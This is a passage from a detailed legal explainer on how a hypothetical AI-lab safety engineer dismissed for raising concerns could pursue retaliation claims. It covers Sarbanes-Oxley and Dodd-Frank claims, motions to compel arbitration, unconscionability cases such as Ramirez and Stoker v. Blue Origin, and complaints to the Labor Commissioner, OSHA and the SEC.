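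An engineer who wins is entitled to reinstatement, back pay with interest, compensation for other losses and lawyers' fees, but not punitive damages. Either side can insist on a jury. The engineer would first have had to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the dismissal, by 9 September 2026.

### Dodd-Frank pays more but allows arbitration

The Dodd-Frank Act also created a separate retaliation claim for people who report securities violations. It offers double back pay, so the engineer would receive $800,000 for a year's lost salary, and it lets the employee sue without going to the Labor Department first. But it has no provision barring forced arbitration.

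Trevor Murray, whose case produced the 2024 decision, was a research strategist at UBS who said the bank had dismissed him for objecting to pressure to skew his reports. He sued under Dodd-Frank, and in January 2014 a federal judge in New York sent the claim to arbitration. The judge refused to apply SOX's ban on forced arbitration, even though Murray might have had a SOX claim on the same facts. Murray then brought that SOX claim in court and won a jury verdict in 2017, but an appeal court later set it aside because of the jury instructions.

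Two federal appeals courts have since agreed that Dodd-Frank claims can be forced into arbitration. In Khazin v. TD Ameritrade (2014), the Third Circuit reasoned that Congress must have left an arbitration ban out of this provision on purpose, because it had added bans to other whistleblower provisions in the same Act. The Second Circuit followed in Daly v. Citigroup (2019). Erin Daly had also brought a SOX claim, which could not be forced into arbitration, but it was dismissed because she had not properly pursued it through the Labor Department.

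A Dodd-Frank claim also requires a report to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, complained only to senior management before the company dismissed him. In Digital Realty v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he was not a whistleblower under the Act. The hypothetical engineer, who wrote only to a manager, would lose for the same reason. Employees who do report to the SEC can seek double back pay under Dodd-Frank, but the company can send that claim to arbitration.

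### When a lawsuit mixes claims

Most dismissed employees have several claims from the same events. The engineer at the listed lab could combine the SOX claim with claims under section 1102.5, SB 53 and California's public-policy rule, and the lab would ask the judge to send the state claims to arbitration.

When an arbitration clause covers SOX claims, judges usually strike it out for the SOX claim only. An employee could argue that the whole agreement is void, because subsection (e) invalidates an agreement that "requires arbitration of a dispute arising under this section". Read literally, that covers any broad clause that doesn't exempt SOX claims. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument in Holmes v. Air Liquide (2012) because it would mean the 2010 Act had cancelled most broad arbitration agreements in the country. Holmes had brought discrimination claims and no SOX claim, so an employee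 with a SOX claim would be better placed to make the argument. It fails from the start if the company's clause exempts SOX claims, as OpenAI's does.

An employee can also argue that the claims are too closely connected to separate. This argument succeeded in Stewart v. Doral Financial (2014), where a bank's chief accounting officer brought Sarbanes-Oxley and contract claims. The judge in Puerto Rico kept both in court because an arbitrator hearing the contract claim would have had to decide whether the bank had violated Sarbanes-Oxley. That reasoning is sensible in practice but hard to reconcile with Dean Witter Reynolds v. Byrd (1985), in which the Supreme Court required federal judges to send claims to arbitration if the contract calls for it, even when that splits a case into two proceedings.

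Most judges therefore split the case, then decide whether to let the SOX claim proceed alongside the arbitration or pause it until the arbitrator has finished. In Hansen v. Musk, the judge paused Karl Hansen's SOX claim, and he lost it without any court hearing the evidence.

### How Hansen lost a claim that could not go to arbitration

In March 2018 Hansen started working in security at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. He reported thefts that he believed had cost Tesla tens of millions of dollars, drug trafficking that he linked to Mexican cartels, improper contracts and hacking of employees' communications. In June Tesla eliminated his job and outsourced the work to U.S. Security Associates, which hired him. He complained to the SEC on 9 August. On 30 August Elon Musk saw him guarding an entrance and, Hansen alleged, demanded his removal. The security firm soon moved him to another site.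 He sued Tesla, Musk and the firm in 2019.

The firm's employment agreement contained an arbitration clause. In 2020 the judge sent most of Hansen's claims to arbitration. The judge kept the SOX claim in court, because the defendants accepted that it could not be arbitrated, but put it on hold. Hansen then hurt his case by adding to the arbitration a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim that he had not included in his lawsuit.

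The arbitrator, a retired judge, heard evidence over three days in April 2022 and rejected all of Hansen's claims. Sirianni's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which Hansen's lawyer later filed in the Supreme Court, reprints the award. Hansen had admitted sending large numbers of confidential documents to journalists, his girlfriend and others. The arbitrator found that Tesla had him moved for this reason, not because of his SEC complaint. He also found that nobody could reasonably have thought the complaint concerned securities law, because it described ordinary thefts and drug offences. Hansen had testified that he did not know what Tesla told its shareholders.

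A jury applying SOX might have viewed some of the evidence differently. On 23 August a Tesla security supervisor emailed Musk and others under the subject line "Karl Hansen - SEC Whistleblower - Immediate Attention?" After receiving the email, the compliance officer who had been looking into Hansen's allegations began investigating Hansen. The arbitrator applied the Dodd-Frank test, which required the SEC complaint to be the decisive cause, whereas under SOX it need only have contributed. That difference could not have changed the outcome, because both laws require a reasonable belief that the report concerned a relevant violation.

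Hansen did not object when the district judge confirmed the award, which turned it into a court judgment. The defendants then argued that the arbitrator's findings also defeated the SOX claim under issue preclusion, the rule that a party cannot reopen a question it has already argued and lost. The judge agreed. The rule applies if the question is identical, the earlier tribunal decided it and needed to do so, and the party had a full and fair chance to argue it.

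In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. Judge Holly Thomas began with section 13 of the FAA, which gives a judgment confirming an award the same force as any other judgment. Subsection (e) forbids compulsory arbitration of SOX claims, she reasoned, but it does not limit the effect of an arbitrator's findings on other claims. Courts already give such effect to some findings by government agencies that could not have heard the later claim. She accepted that an award can never decide a SOX claim itself, and that an unconfirmed award has no effect on a SOX claim. She thought employees could protect themselves by bringing only the SOX claim, since plaintiffs choose what to plead.

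Judge Daniel Collins dissented on the SOX claim. Starting with Alexander v. Gardner-Denver (1974), the Supreme Court had refused to let an arbitrator's decision block a statutory claim that the arbitrator had no authority to decide. 14 Penn Plaza v. Pyett (2009) narrowed that rule but kept it for cases like Hansen's. Collins thought Hansen's position was stronger than those of the earlier employees, because none of their statutes had banned arbitration so plainly. He also disagreed with the majority about Byrd, arguing that the Supreme Court could allow judges to split cases between arbitration and court because judges remained free to deny an award any effect on the claims left in court.

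Collins has the stronger argument about confirmation. The majority treated confirmation as the step that gives an award its power over a SOX claim, but it involves almost no review. The judge confirmed Hansen's award in a one-page order, without re-examining the evidence. The majority's point about choice is fairer to Hansen, who voluntarily brought the Dodd-Frank claim to the arbitrator, than it would be to an employee whose employer had forced every other claim into arbitration.

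Sirianni asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 24-1109), warning that employers could use arbitration of side issues to defeat SOX claims. The court refused without giving reasons on 30 June 2025, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2025). A refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision. Appeals courts elsewhere may follow Collins, but Hansen binds federal judges in California, where Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters.

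### What the engineer can do about it

At the listed lab, the effect of Hansen would depend on what the arbitrator decided about the engineer's state claims:

- If the arbitrator found that the email played no part in the dismissal, a judge would probably throw out the SOX claim once a court had confirmed the award.
- If the arbitrator found that the email was not a "substantial motivating reason", the test for a public-policy claim, the SOX claim should survive. A lesser reason can still be a contributing factor.
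- If the arbitrator held that SB 53 did not cover the engineer's job, that would not affect the SOX claim at all.
- If the arbitrator found that the email did contribute, the engineer could use the finding against the lab, which is as bound by the award as the engineer is.

The engineer could avoid the danger by bringing the SOX claim alone, as Thomas suggested. But the state claims offer things that SOX does not, such as punitive damages, and SB 53 might protect a warning that SOX does not cover. The deadlines for the state claims would also keep running while the SOX claim went through the Labor Department and the court. If a judge then held that the email did not report fraud, as Beeler first held about Baig's reports, it might be too late to arbitrate the state claims.

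An engineer who brings all the claims can ask the judge not to pause the SOX claim, on the ground that a pause could let the arbitrator's findings decide it. Byrd does not prevent a judge from letting the two proceedings run at the same time. The request has to come early. According to the U.S. Department of Labor digest, the employee in Raw v. Bank of New York Mellon (2012) lost the benefit of subsection (e) because he first relied on it on appeal.

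## Opposing the motion to compel arbitration

An employee without a SOX claim who sues an AI lab for dismissing them over safety concerns can expect the company to move to compel arbitration. Reporting the problem to officials first does not prevent such a motion. In a case before the Santa Barbara County Superior Court, an employee alleged that a company operating an oil lease dismissed them in January 2024 for reporting spills and safety violations to several agencies, including the SEC. The company moved to compel arbitration in February 2026.

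In a California state court, a judge decides the motion without a jury, mostly from written declarations.

### Whether the employee agreed

The company must show that an arbitration agreement more likely than not exists. The Ventura County Superior Court's *Saeed Arjomand Bigdeli vs Tesla, Inc* (2026), a tentative ruling in a car buyer's lawsuit, describes the steps. The company first produces a copy of the agreement. If the other side then states under oath that they never saw it or do not remember signing it, the company needs admissible evidence that they accepted it.

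An OpenAI engineer who truthfully did not remember accepting the arbitration agreement could make the company produce records from its application system, because neither the applicant's name nor a signature appears on the agreement. That would delay the motion but probably not defeat it. In a case involving Tesla, the company's manager had not seen the buyer accept the terms and produced no screenshots, yet the judge inferred consent because the buyer had ordered the car and taken delivery. It helped Tesla that the buyer filed no opposition. California courts can also treat an employee's continued work as acceptance of an arbitration clause.

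Employees have less to gain from arguing that the FAA does not apply. The Ventura judge found that Tesla had not proved a link to interstate commerce, but still granted the motion under California's arbitration statute. Many employers avoid the issue by naming the FAA in the contract, as OpenAI does. A California appeals court held in Tuufuli v. West Coast Dental that this is enough for the FAA to apply, but according to *This Quarter in ADR* (Kruis, 2026), the California Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to review that decision.

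Safety cases rarely raise a close question about whether the arbitration clause covers the claim. The employee has to show that the clause cannot be read to cover it, and a broad clause like the hypothetical engineer's plainly covers a retaliation claim.

### When the arbitrator decides whether the clause is valid

A delegation provision can prevent a judge from considering whether an arbitration agreement is fair. In the leading case, Rent-A-Center v. Jackson (2010), Antonio Jackson sued for race discrimination and argued that his arbitration agreement was unconscionable, partly because it limited the exchange of evidence. The agreement gave the arbitrator exclusive authority over disputes about its enforceability. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court treated that provision as a separate arbitration agreement within the larger one. Jackson had attacked only the larger agreement in the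 lower courts, so the arbitrator had to decide whether it was valid.

An employee can respond in two ways. One is to argue that the contract does not clearly let the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is valid. In the Ninth Circuit's *Ruiz v. Kelly Services Global, LLC* (2026), the agreement listed the claims that would go to arbitration but did not mention disputes about the agreement itself, and the court held that it delegated nothing to the arbitrator. Kruis describes a stricter California ruling from March 2026, *Wright v. WellQuest*, about a death at a care home. The contract let the arbitrator decide "whether a claim or dispute must be arbitrated". The appeal court held that this did not clearly include whether the agreement was enforceable, so a judge could decide that.

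This argument is hard to make against OpenAI's wording, which mentions validity and enforceability and covers any claim that the agreement is "void or voidable".

Employees have also relied on severability clauses, which remove invalid terms and keep the rest. They argue that if a contract contemplates a court striking out a term, the parties cannot clearly have meant an arbitrator to decide validity. Some California appeal courts have accepted this argument. Judge Tung (2026) rejected it for the Ninth Circuit on 19 March in *Sandler v. Modernizing Medicine, Inc*. Kara Sandler's employment contract adopted the rules of the arbitration provider JAMS, which let the arbitrator decide validity. The Ninth Circuit held that this was a clear delegation, and that a severability clause only applies if a court reaches the question anyway. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Reverses Denial of Motion to Compel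 Arbitration* notes that the court treated the clarity of a delegation as a question of federal law, so the trial judge was wrong to follow the California decisions.

The choice of court therefore matters. A San Francisco engineer with only state-law claims against a California company can normally stay in state court, where the older decisions still carry weight. A SOX lawsuit must be filed in federal court, where the Sandler rule would apply to any state claims the engineer adds.

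The other response is to argue that the delegation provision is itself unfair. In *Bielski v. Coinbase* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the employee or customer must say they are challenging the provision and explain why each argument applies to it, although they may reuse arguments against the whole agreement. Former Twitter employees failed to do this in the Northern District of California's *Cornet v. Twitter, Inc.* (2023). They argued at length that their arbitration agreements were unconscionable but addressed the delegation provisions in a footnote, so the judge left the unconscionability argument to the arbitrator.

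Even a challenge to the delegation clause itself is hard to win. In Rent-A-Center, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a limit on depositions might make it unfair to arbitrate a discrimination claim, which depends on disputed facts. He said it is much harder to show that the same limit makes it unfair to arbitrate whether a contract is valid, which may need no depositions. OpenAI also pays the arbitrator, so the employee cannot object to the cost. The employee may do best to challenge the sentence that extends delegation to any future contract with the company, since an applicant cannot know what those contracts will contain. But a judge could cut that sentence and enforce the rest.

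A challenge works better if it concerns how the company imposed the agreement. TEKsystems, a staffing company, introduced a mandatory arbitration agreement 22 months after employees had started a class action, and told them that class actions were wasteful. The law firm Proskauer's *Avery v. TEKsystems, Inc* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit let the trial judge decide the challenge, despite a provision delegating such questions to the arbitrator, because the objection concerned the entire agreement. An engineer suing alone over a dismissal will rarely have facts like these.

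If the delegation provision stands, the engineer can still argue to the arbitrator that the arbitration clause is invalid. Winning that argument should send the case back to court, but it would not help colleagues. According to Proskauer's *Courts Must Evaluate Enforceability of Arbitration Agreements Individually* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in O'Dell v. Aya Healthcare that employees could not use other arbitrators' rulings to invalidate their own agreements.

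### California's minimum conditions

Whoever decides validity, judge or arbitrator, has to apply California contract law. Its starting point is Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services (2000), in which two employees sued under the state's discrimination law. The California Supreme Court refused to exempt such claims from arbitration. But the Legislature created those rights for the public's benefit and an employee cannot sign them away, so the court required any mandatory arbitration agreement that covers them to meet five conditions. Justice Corrigan (2024), in *Ramirez v. Charter Communications, Inc*, restated them for a unanimous court:

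- The arbitrator must be neutral.
- The employee must be able to obtain more than minimal evidence before the hearing.
- The arbitrator must issue a written award.
- The arbitrator must be able to grant any remedy that a court could.
- The employee must not have to pay unreasonable costs, or any of the arbitrator's fees, to have the case heard.

Little v. Auto Stiegler (2003) extended these conditions to Tameny claims, which allege dismissal in violation of public policy. Alexander Little, a service manager at a car dealership, said the dealership demoted and then dismissed him for investigating and reporting warranty fraud. The court reasoned that a claim based on a fundamental public policy is almost by definition one that an employee cannot waive in advance. A safety engineer's public-policy claim therefore gets the same protection. The reasoning should also cover claims under section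 1102.5 and SB 53, because those statutes protect the public as well as the employee.

OpenAI's terms on choosing the arbitrator, the written award and costs appear to meet these conditions, and the arbitrator can grant any remedy available to the individual employee. The condition about evidence is the most open to dispute.

### Three depositions and ten written questions

Angelica Ramirez's case is the best guide. Charter, a telecommunications company, hired her in July 2019 and dismissed her in May 2020, and she sued for discrimination and retaliation. Charter's rules allowed each side four depositions, 20 written questions and 15 requests for documents. Ramirez said she needed to depose at least seven people: her former supervisor, a personnel officer, the four people the supervisor had hired while she was on pregnancy leave, and someone who knew the company's leave policies. The Court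 of Appeal found the limit unconscionable because it would have kept her from proving her case.

The Supreme Court disagreed for two reasons. First, fairness depends on what the parties knew when they made the contract, so the number of witnesses Ramirez turned out to need in 2020 was irrelevant. Second, Charter's rules required the arbitrator to resolve disputes about evidence so that both sides had a "full and equal opportunity" to present their case, which Corrigan read as authority to order more depositions.

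OpenAI allows three fact-witness depositions, compared with Charter's four, and half as many written questions as Charter did, but it sets no cap on document requests. It also expressly authorizes the arbitrator to allow more discovery if that is appropriate for an adequate opportunity to present relevant evidence. Courts would very probably uphold these limits. In Fitz v. NCR (2004), by contrast, the court rejected an employer's limit of two depositions, with a "compelling need" required for any others.

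After Ramirez, the hypothetical engineer can raise the need to question four people with the arbitrator, who may or may not accept the argument, but cannot use it to challenge the arbitration clause.

### What makes a clause unconscionable

An agreement that meets the five conditions must also pass the ordinary test of unconscionability. The test has a procedural part, about how the company obtained the employee's consent, and a substantive part, about whether the terms are unfairly one-sided. The employee must prove some of each, but the more they prove of one, the less they need of the other.

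A standard contract that the employee must accept or lose the job is procedurally unconscionable to a low degree, and surprise or pressure raises the degree. California courts have applied this rule to lawyers and senior executives as well as junior staff. Because the courts are especially concerned about the pressure employers put on "all but the most sought-after employees", an AI lab might reply that engineers earning $400,000 can negotiate. That reply is weak if the engineer could negotiate the salary but not the arbitration clause, and weaker still at OpenAI, where applicants accept the clause before receiving a job offer.

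In February 2026, the California Supreme Court separated the unfairness of how a contract is made from the unfairness of its terms in Fuentes v. Empire Nissan. Evangelina Yanez Fuentes had five minutes to review a packet of papers that included an arbitration clause in blurred, tiny print. Kruis explains that the court counted the print as strong evidence of procedural unfairness, but held that a fair term does not become unfair because it is hard to read. An employee who was rushed or misled therefore still has to show that the terms are unfair.

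The California Court of Appeal's *Stoker v. Blue Origin, LLC* (2026) comes closest to an AI safety dispute. Craig Stoker, a senior director at the rocket company, lost his job in October 2022 after a series of complaints about its safety practices. When the company hired him, a recruiter had told him that "everybody always signs" its terms. The court found four of them unfair:

- The clause covered every possible claim between Stoker and the company, its affiliates or its staff, for ever. Debris from a Blue Origin rocket could have hit his house years later, and he would have had to arbitrate.
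- Stoker's likely claims, including whistleblowing, went to arbitration, while the company could go to court over trade secrets, confidentiality and the poaching of staff.
- Stoker gave up a jury even for claims that stayed in court.
- He gave up the right to sue on the state's behalf under the Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA).

An employee whose case is only about safety can raise all of these objections, because they concern the contract, not the reason for the dismissal. It made no difference that Stoker had never brought a PAGA claim.

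OpenAI's lawyers have avoided all four problems. The agreement is limited to employment disputes and also binds the company, including over trade secrets. The jury waiver applies to the claims that go to arbitration. PAGA claims on behalf of other employees are on hold in court until the arbitrator has decided the employee's own. (That hold can be fatal. In Sorokunov v. NetApp, which Kruis also summarises, an arbitrator rejected an employee's own claims, and the California courts then held that he had no standing to bring the PAGA claim.)

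OpenAI's term on temporary court orders is more doubtful. California's arbitration statute allows these orders only if the award might otherwise come too late, and OpenAI's term adds a ground covering confidentiality agreements. Corrigan held that Charter's exception for court orders was one-sided because it went beyond the statute. But Charter's exception also let courts issue permanent orders, whereas OpenAI leaves every final decision to the arbitrator.

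xAI's position could be different. If the company could take Xuechen Li to court because its arbitration clause exempts trade secret claims, Devin Kim could make the argument that worked for Stoker. xAI would then have to justify the exemption, and courts accept a justification based on business needs but not one based on a preference for judges. Charter suggested at oral argument that its claims needed quick action, but the court declined to consider the point because Charter raised it so late. A lab that feared losing a model's weights could raise the point in time and would have a stronger case, although the right to seek a temporary court order already meets much of the need for quick action.

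Federal judges can be more forgiving. Proskauer's *Cocom v. ABM Aviation, Inc* (2026) describes a Ninth Circuit decision that found a clause covering employment claims balanced enough, because an employee is far more likely to sue the employer than the reverse.

### Cutting out a bad term or refusing the whole clause

A court that finds a term of the arbitration agreement unfair may still send the case to arbitration. In Little, the agreement let either side appeal an award of more than $50,000 to a second arbitrator, which mostly helped the employer because large awards usually go to employees. The court struck out that term and sent the case to arbitration.

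Ramirez sets out when a court should remove unfair terms from an arbitration agreement and enforce the rest. The court must first ask whether illegality taints the contract's central purpose. If not, it asks whether deleting or narrowing the unfair terms would cure the problem, because a judge may not add terms the parties never agreed to. Finally, it asks whether removing them serves the interests of justice, or would only reward an employer that wrote a one-sided contract hoping nobody would challenge it. Justice Corrigan rejected any rule based on the number of unfair terms, but accepted that the more there are, the less likely it is that a court should remove them and enforce the rest.

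The agreement in Ramirez had three unconscionable terms. It exempted Charter's own claims from arbitration, set a deadline that could shorten the time to sue from three years to one, and required an employee who resisted arbitration and lost to pay Charter's legal costs. The case went back to the Court of Appeal, which in 2025 refused to remove those terms and enforce the rest. The Court of Appeal followed the same reasoning in Stoker. Deleting the exemption for trade secret claims would have forced those claims into arbitration, which neither side had agreed to, and narrowing the clause to employment disputes would have required the court to add words.

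An exemption from arbitration for the employer's lawsuits is the most useful flaw an employee can find, because a judge cannot easily fix it. By contrast, a judge could simply delete OpenAI's extra ground for temporary orders, leaving a balanced agreement.

Before opposing the motion, an engineer should also check whether the contract has a term like Charter's that would make them pay the company's legal costs if they lose. The court struck down Charter's term because California's discrimination law makes an employee pay a winning employer's fees only if the claim was groundless. Section 1102.5 provides for fees only to a successful employee, so the objection to such a term should be at least as strong in a whistleblower case, but a company might still threaten to use it.

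### Sexual harassment and the 2022 Act

Congress's 2022 law on sexual assault and sexual harassment (EFAA) gives the strongest defence to a motion to compel, but it does not cover a case based only on safety concerns. The Act lets a person who alleges harassment keep their "case" out of arbitration, and courts have read "case" to include the person's other claims. Manatt's *Employee Doesn’t Have to Cite EFAA to Avoid Arbitration* describes a December 2025 ruling, Quilala v. Securitas, in which a California appeal court kept all of an employee's claims in court, not just the harassment claim. Ogletree Deakins reports that another panel extended the Act to harassment based on sexual orientation.

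The Act has twice kept claims against SpaceX, xAI's owner, in court. One case was the California appeal that Elletson reported in November 2025. In the other, a federal judge in the Los Angeles district refused in January 2026 to send a senior security manager's claims to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). Her discrimination and retaliation claims stayed in court because they were intertwined with harassment allegations that were not frivolous. The contract's delegation provision did not help SpaceX, because under the Act judges decide whether the Act applies. The Act did not protect SpaceX employees who alleged only pay discrimination, and a judge tentatively sent them to arbitration.

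The Act can cover a safety dispute if harassment was part of it. Stoker alleged that managers ignored his warnings because they thought he should "man up", and the trial court refused to compel arbitration on that basis. Blue Origin objected that this described discrimination at most. The appeal court did not decide the point, because it found the contract unconscionable anyway. An engineer would have a good argument if managers answered safety warnings with sexual insults, but not if they were merely dismissive. A court may dismiss a harassment claim as frivolous if it was added only to avoid arbitration.

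### A later contract that names a court

A later agreement between a company and an employee can override an earlier arbitration clause. In July 2025, Leslie Berland's suit against X stayed in court because of stock award agreements she had signed with Twitter after agreeing to arbitration. Law360's *Berland v. X Corp., Successor in Interest to Twitter, Inc* records that X appealed and that the parties settled the $20 million case in spring 2026, so no appeal court has ruled on the reasoning.

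The argument only partly helps a safety engineer. Berland was suing for severance benefits. A court clause in a share agreement naturally covers disputes about the shares, so the hypothetical engineer could use it to claim that the company wrongly cancelled the $1.5 million in equity. Applying it to a claim that the dismissal was retaliation is much harder. Inconsistency between documents is not enough on its own either. Proskauer's *Santana v. Studebaker Health Care Ctr., LLC* (2026) describes an employee who signed three arbitration papers that conflicted over PAGA claims. The appeal court still sent him to arbitration because all three showed a clear intention to arbitrate.

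### When the company loses its right to arbitrate

Any employee, including one whose case rests only on safety concerns, can argue that the company waived arbitration by litigating in court first. In Morgan v. Sundance (2022), a Taco Bell franchisee defended a worker's lawsuit for nearly eight months before asking for arbitration. Lower courts had required the worker to show that the delay harmed her, but the Supreme Court unanimously removed that requirement because it did not apply to other contracts. The California Supreme Court did the same in Quach v. California Commerce Club (2024), where an employer had litigated for 13 months. Under Quach, the employee must still prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company knew of its right to arbitrate and intentionally gave it up.

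Suppose the engineer sues on 1 June 2026. If the lab mentions arbitration in its first response and files the motion in September, it keeps its right to arbitrate. If it says nothing about arbitration, questions the engineer under oath in October, loses an attempt to have the case thrown out in January and only then files the motion, the engineer has a strong argument that it has waived that right. Careful employers protect themselves by saying early that they intend to arbitrate. The retailer Michaels did so after Teresa Armstrong sued it in October 2017, and the Ninth Circuit let it compel arbitration even though it had sent her written questions before filing its motion (ADR Services, 2023).

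OpenAI's delegation provision assigns questions of "waiver" to the arbitrator. An employee can argue that this wording is not clear enough to cover waiver through a company's conduct in a lawsuit, which the judge, unlike the arbitrator, has seen firsthand.

A company can also lose the right to arbitrate after the judge has granted the motion. California law lets the employee return to court if the employer doesn't pay the arbitration provider within 30 days of a fee's due date. In Hohenshelt v. Superior Court (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the FAA does not override this rule, but narrowed it so that the employer loses arbitration only if its failure to pay was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. If a clerk's error delays payment of a fee due on 1 June until 3 July, the engineer stays in arbitration, but can probably go back to the judge if the lab ignores repeated invoices.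 OpenAI might argue that California's rule does not apply because its agreement gives priority to the FAA and then Delaware law.

Outside California, an employer that doesn't pay its arbitration fees can stall an employee's claim. X refused to pay for arbitrations that former Twitter workers had started, and in August 2025 a federal court in Washington State ordered it to arbitrate and pay the fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Forced to Arbitrate Laid-Off Twitter Workers’ Claims, Pay Fees* (2025). A month later, the federal appeals court in New York held in a similar case that a judge had no authority to make X pay, according to Bloomberg Tax's *X Corp. Escapes Order to Pay Twitter Worker Arbitration Fees* (2025).

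### Appeals against the decision

The rules on appeals favour the company. It can appeal at once if the judge refuses to compel arbitration, but an employee who loses the motion usually has to complete the arbitration before appealing. The Supreme Court held in Coinbase v. Bielski (2023) that a federal trial court must also pause the claims at issue while the company appeals, and Berland's state claims were paused for that reason. California changed its rule from 2024 so that an appeal no longer automatically halts the case in the trial court, though a judge can still pause it. Stoker sued in November 2023 and the trial court ruled for him, but the appeal court only confirmed in April 2026 that he did not have to arbitrate.

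## Complaints to agencies and emergency court orders

If a court grants the company's motion to compel arbitration, the engineer has to take the claim to an arbitrator. A government agency that sues the company over the same dismissal can stay in court, because it isn't a party to the arbitration agreement. The engineer can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the arbitrator considers the case.

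### Why the clause does not bind an agency

Eric Baker agreed to arbitrate any dispute when he applied to work at Waffle House. Sixteen days after he started in 1994, he had a seizure at work, and the company soon dismissed him. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, which sued in its own name for his reinstatement, back pay and damages. An appeals court allowed the agency to seek only orders against further discrimination, because the court thought money for Baker served mainly his private interest, according to Justia's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc* (2002).

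The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned for the majority that the FAA enforces agreements only against those who made them, and that Congress put the EEOC in control of a case once an employee files a charge. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the agency should not win for Baker in court what Baker had agreed to seek only from an arbitrator. The majority accepted that an employee's own conduct can limit what an agency recovers, for example if the employee has already settled.

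California courts apply the same rule to state officials. *In re Uber Technologies Wage and Hour Cases* (2023, on Justia) concerned lawsuits in which the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner accused Uber and Lyft of misclassifying their drivers. The companies wanted an arbitrator to decide any part of the cases that sought money for drivers. The appeal court refused, even though individual drivers would benefit, because both officials sued under their own statutory powers.

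The rule is less secure when an agency judges a dispute instead of bringing a case. In Preston v. Ferrer (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FAA overrode a California law that sent certain disputes to the Labor Commissioner first, because the Commissioner was acting as a neutral decision-maker. A lab could rely on Preston if the Commissioner's own hearing officer upheld a retaliation complaint, but its argument would be much weaker if the Commissioner sued.

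An employer's request for arbitration can still interrupt a state investigation. Justia's *Crestwood Behavioral Health v. Lacy* describes a dismissed employee who filed a retaliation complaint with the Commissioner. Her former employer asked a court to send the complaint to arbitration, without making the Commissioner a party. The judge agreed and also halted the state's investigation. The Commissioner tried to join the case about 100 days after learning of the ruling, but the judge refused. In 2021 the appeal court recognised that the Commissioner could investigate and seek money for an employee whose own claim had gone to arbitration. An engineer whose employer tries this has good reason to tell the Commissioner's office at once.

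### California's Labor Commissioner and Attorney General

The Labor Commissioner is the obvious agency for the hypothetical engineer at a private lab. Section 98.7 of the Labor Code, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), gives the engineer a year from the dismissal to complain, and the office can extend the deadline for good cause. Its investigator can hold an informal hearing at which both sides may subpoena witnesses and documents. The engineer could use a subpoena to get internal messages that an arbitrator might not order the lab to produce.

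If the Commissioner finds retaliation, she or he can issue a citation ordering the employer to pay wages and penalties and to stop the violation, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). The Commissioner can also order reinstatement, but the penalty for disobeying is small. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, says it is up to $100 a day, capped at $20,000, which is about 18 days of the engineer's salary. The Commissioner has to go to court to enforce an order against an employer that refuses to comply.

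SB 53 refers to administrative proceedings and to the California Labor Commissioner's citation process, which suggests that the Legislature expected the Commissioner's office to handle complaints under it. But the office's list of the laws it enforces, *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, goes from section 1102.5 to section 1137 without mentioning SB 53's section 1107.1. An engineer should therefore also complain under sections 1102.5 and 98.6, which are on the list.

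CalMatters (2023), a news site, reported that the office dismissed 228 of the 237 retaliation complaints it decided in 2021, or 96%. Those figures exclude settlements, which may be the more common way for an employee to recover something. The office has a year to notify the parties of its decision, up from 60 days, according to the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *2017 Retaliation Complaint Report*. It had a backlog of 4,878 claims by April 2023, so the engineer could not count on a decision within the year.

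The California Labor Commissioner's Office tells employees that they can still bring a private court case after their complaint is dismissed. An employee with an arbitration clause would usually have to take that case to an arbitrator instead.

The Attorney General can sue over a false or missing safety disclosure under SB 53, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and under the unfair competition law. Such a case could put the missing test results before a judge even if the engineer's own claim never reached court. It would probably bring the engineer little money, because the unfair competition law allows officials to recover wages that workers have already earned, as in the Uber case, and most of the engineer's $1.9 million is pay and equity lost because of the dismissal.

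### OSHA, the SEC and the National Labor Relations Board

At a publicly traded lab, the engineer would file a SOX complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. The department can also bring its own cases in court, even if the employee agreed to arbitration. The law firm WSHB describes a Ninth Circuit decision that applied Waffle House to a lawsuit by the Secretary of Labor over delivery drivers' pay.

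OSHA is supposed to investigate within 60 days, though it often takes much longer. If it finds reasonable cause, it can order the company to reinstate the employee immediately, even while the company contests the finding before an administrative judge. Employers have resisted such orders, and in Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies (2006) the federal appeals court in New York declined to enforce one.

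Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of SOX and found that only 3.6% of whistleblowers won before OSHA and 6.5% won on appeal within the Labor Department. Those figures are two decades old and predate the 2010 amendments. The low success rates help explain why employees with strong cases use their right to move to federal court if they have no final decision after 180 days. Courts generally limit the later lawsuit to the people and acts of retaliation covered in the OSHA complaint, so the complaint still needs care.

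The SEC can punish a company that retaliates against someone who reported to it. In 2014 Paradigm, a private investment adviser, paid $2.2 million to settle charges that included retaliation. The SEC can also act against companies, including private ones, whose contracts discourage reports. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy business, $225,000 for making departing staff give up whistleblower awards. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff on similar grounds.

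The SEC differs from the other agencies mainly in the money it can pay. A person whose original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million can receive between 10% and 30% of what the agency collects. If the engineer's information led the SEC to collect a $20 million penalty from the listed lab, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million. An arbitrator plays no part in the award, and the engineer would not have to prove retaliation. But cases often take years, and few tips lead to awards. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than half of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. The engineer's email to a manager would not qualify by itself, because the SEC pays only for information it receives.

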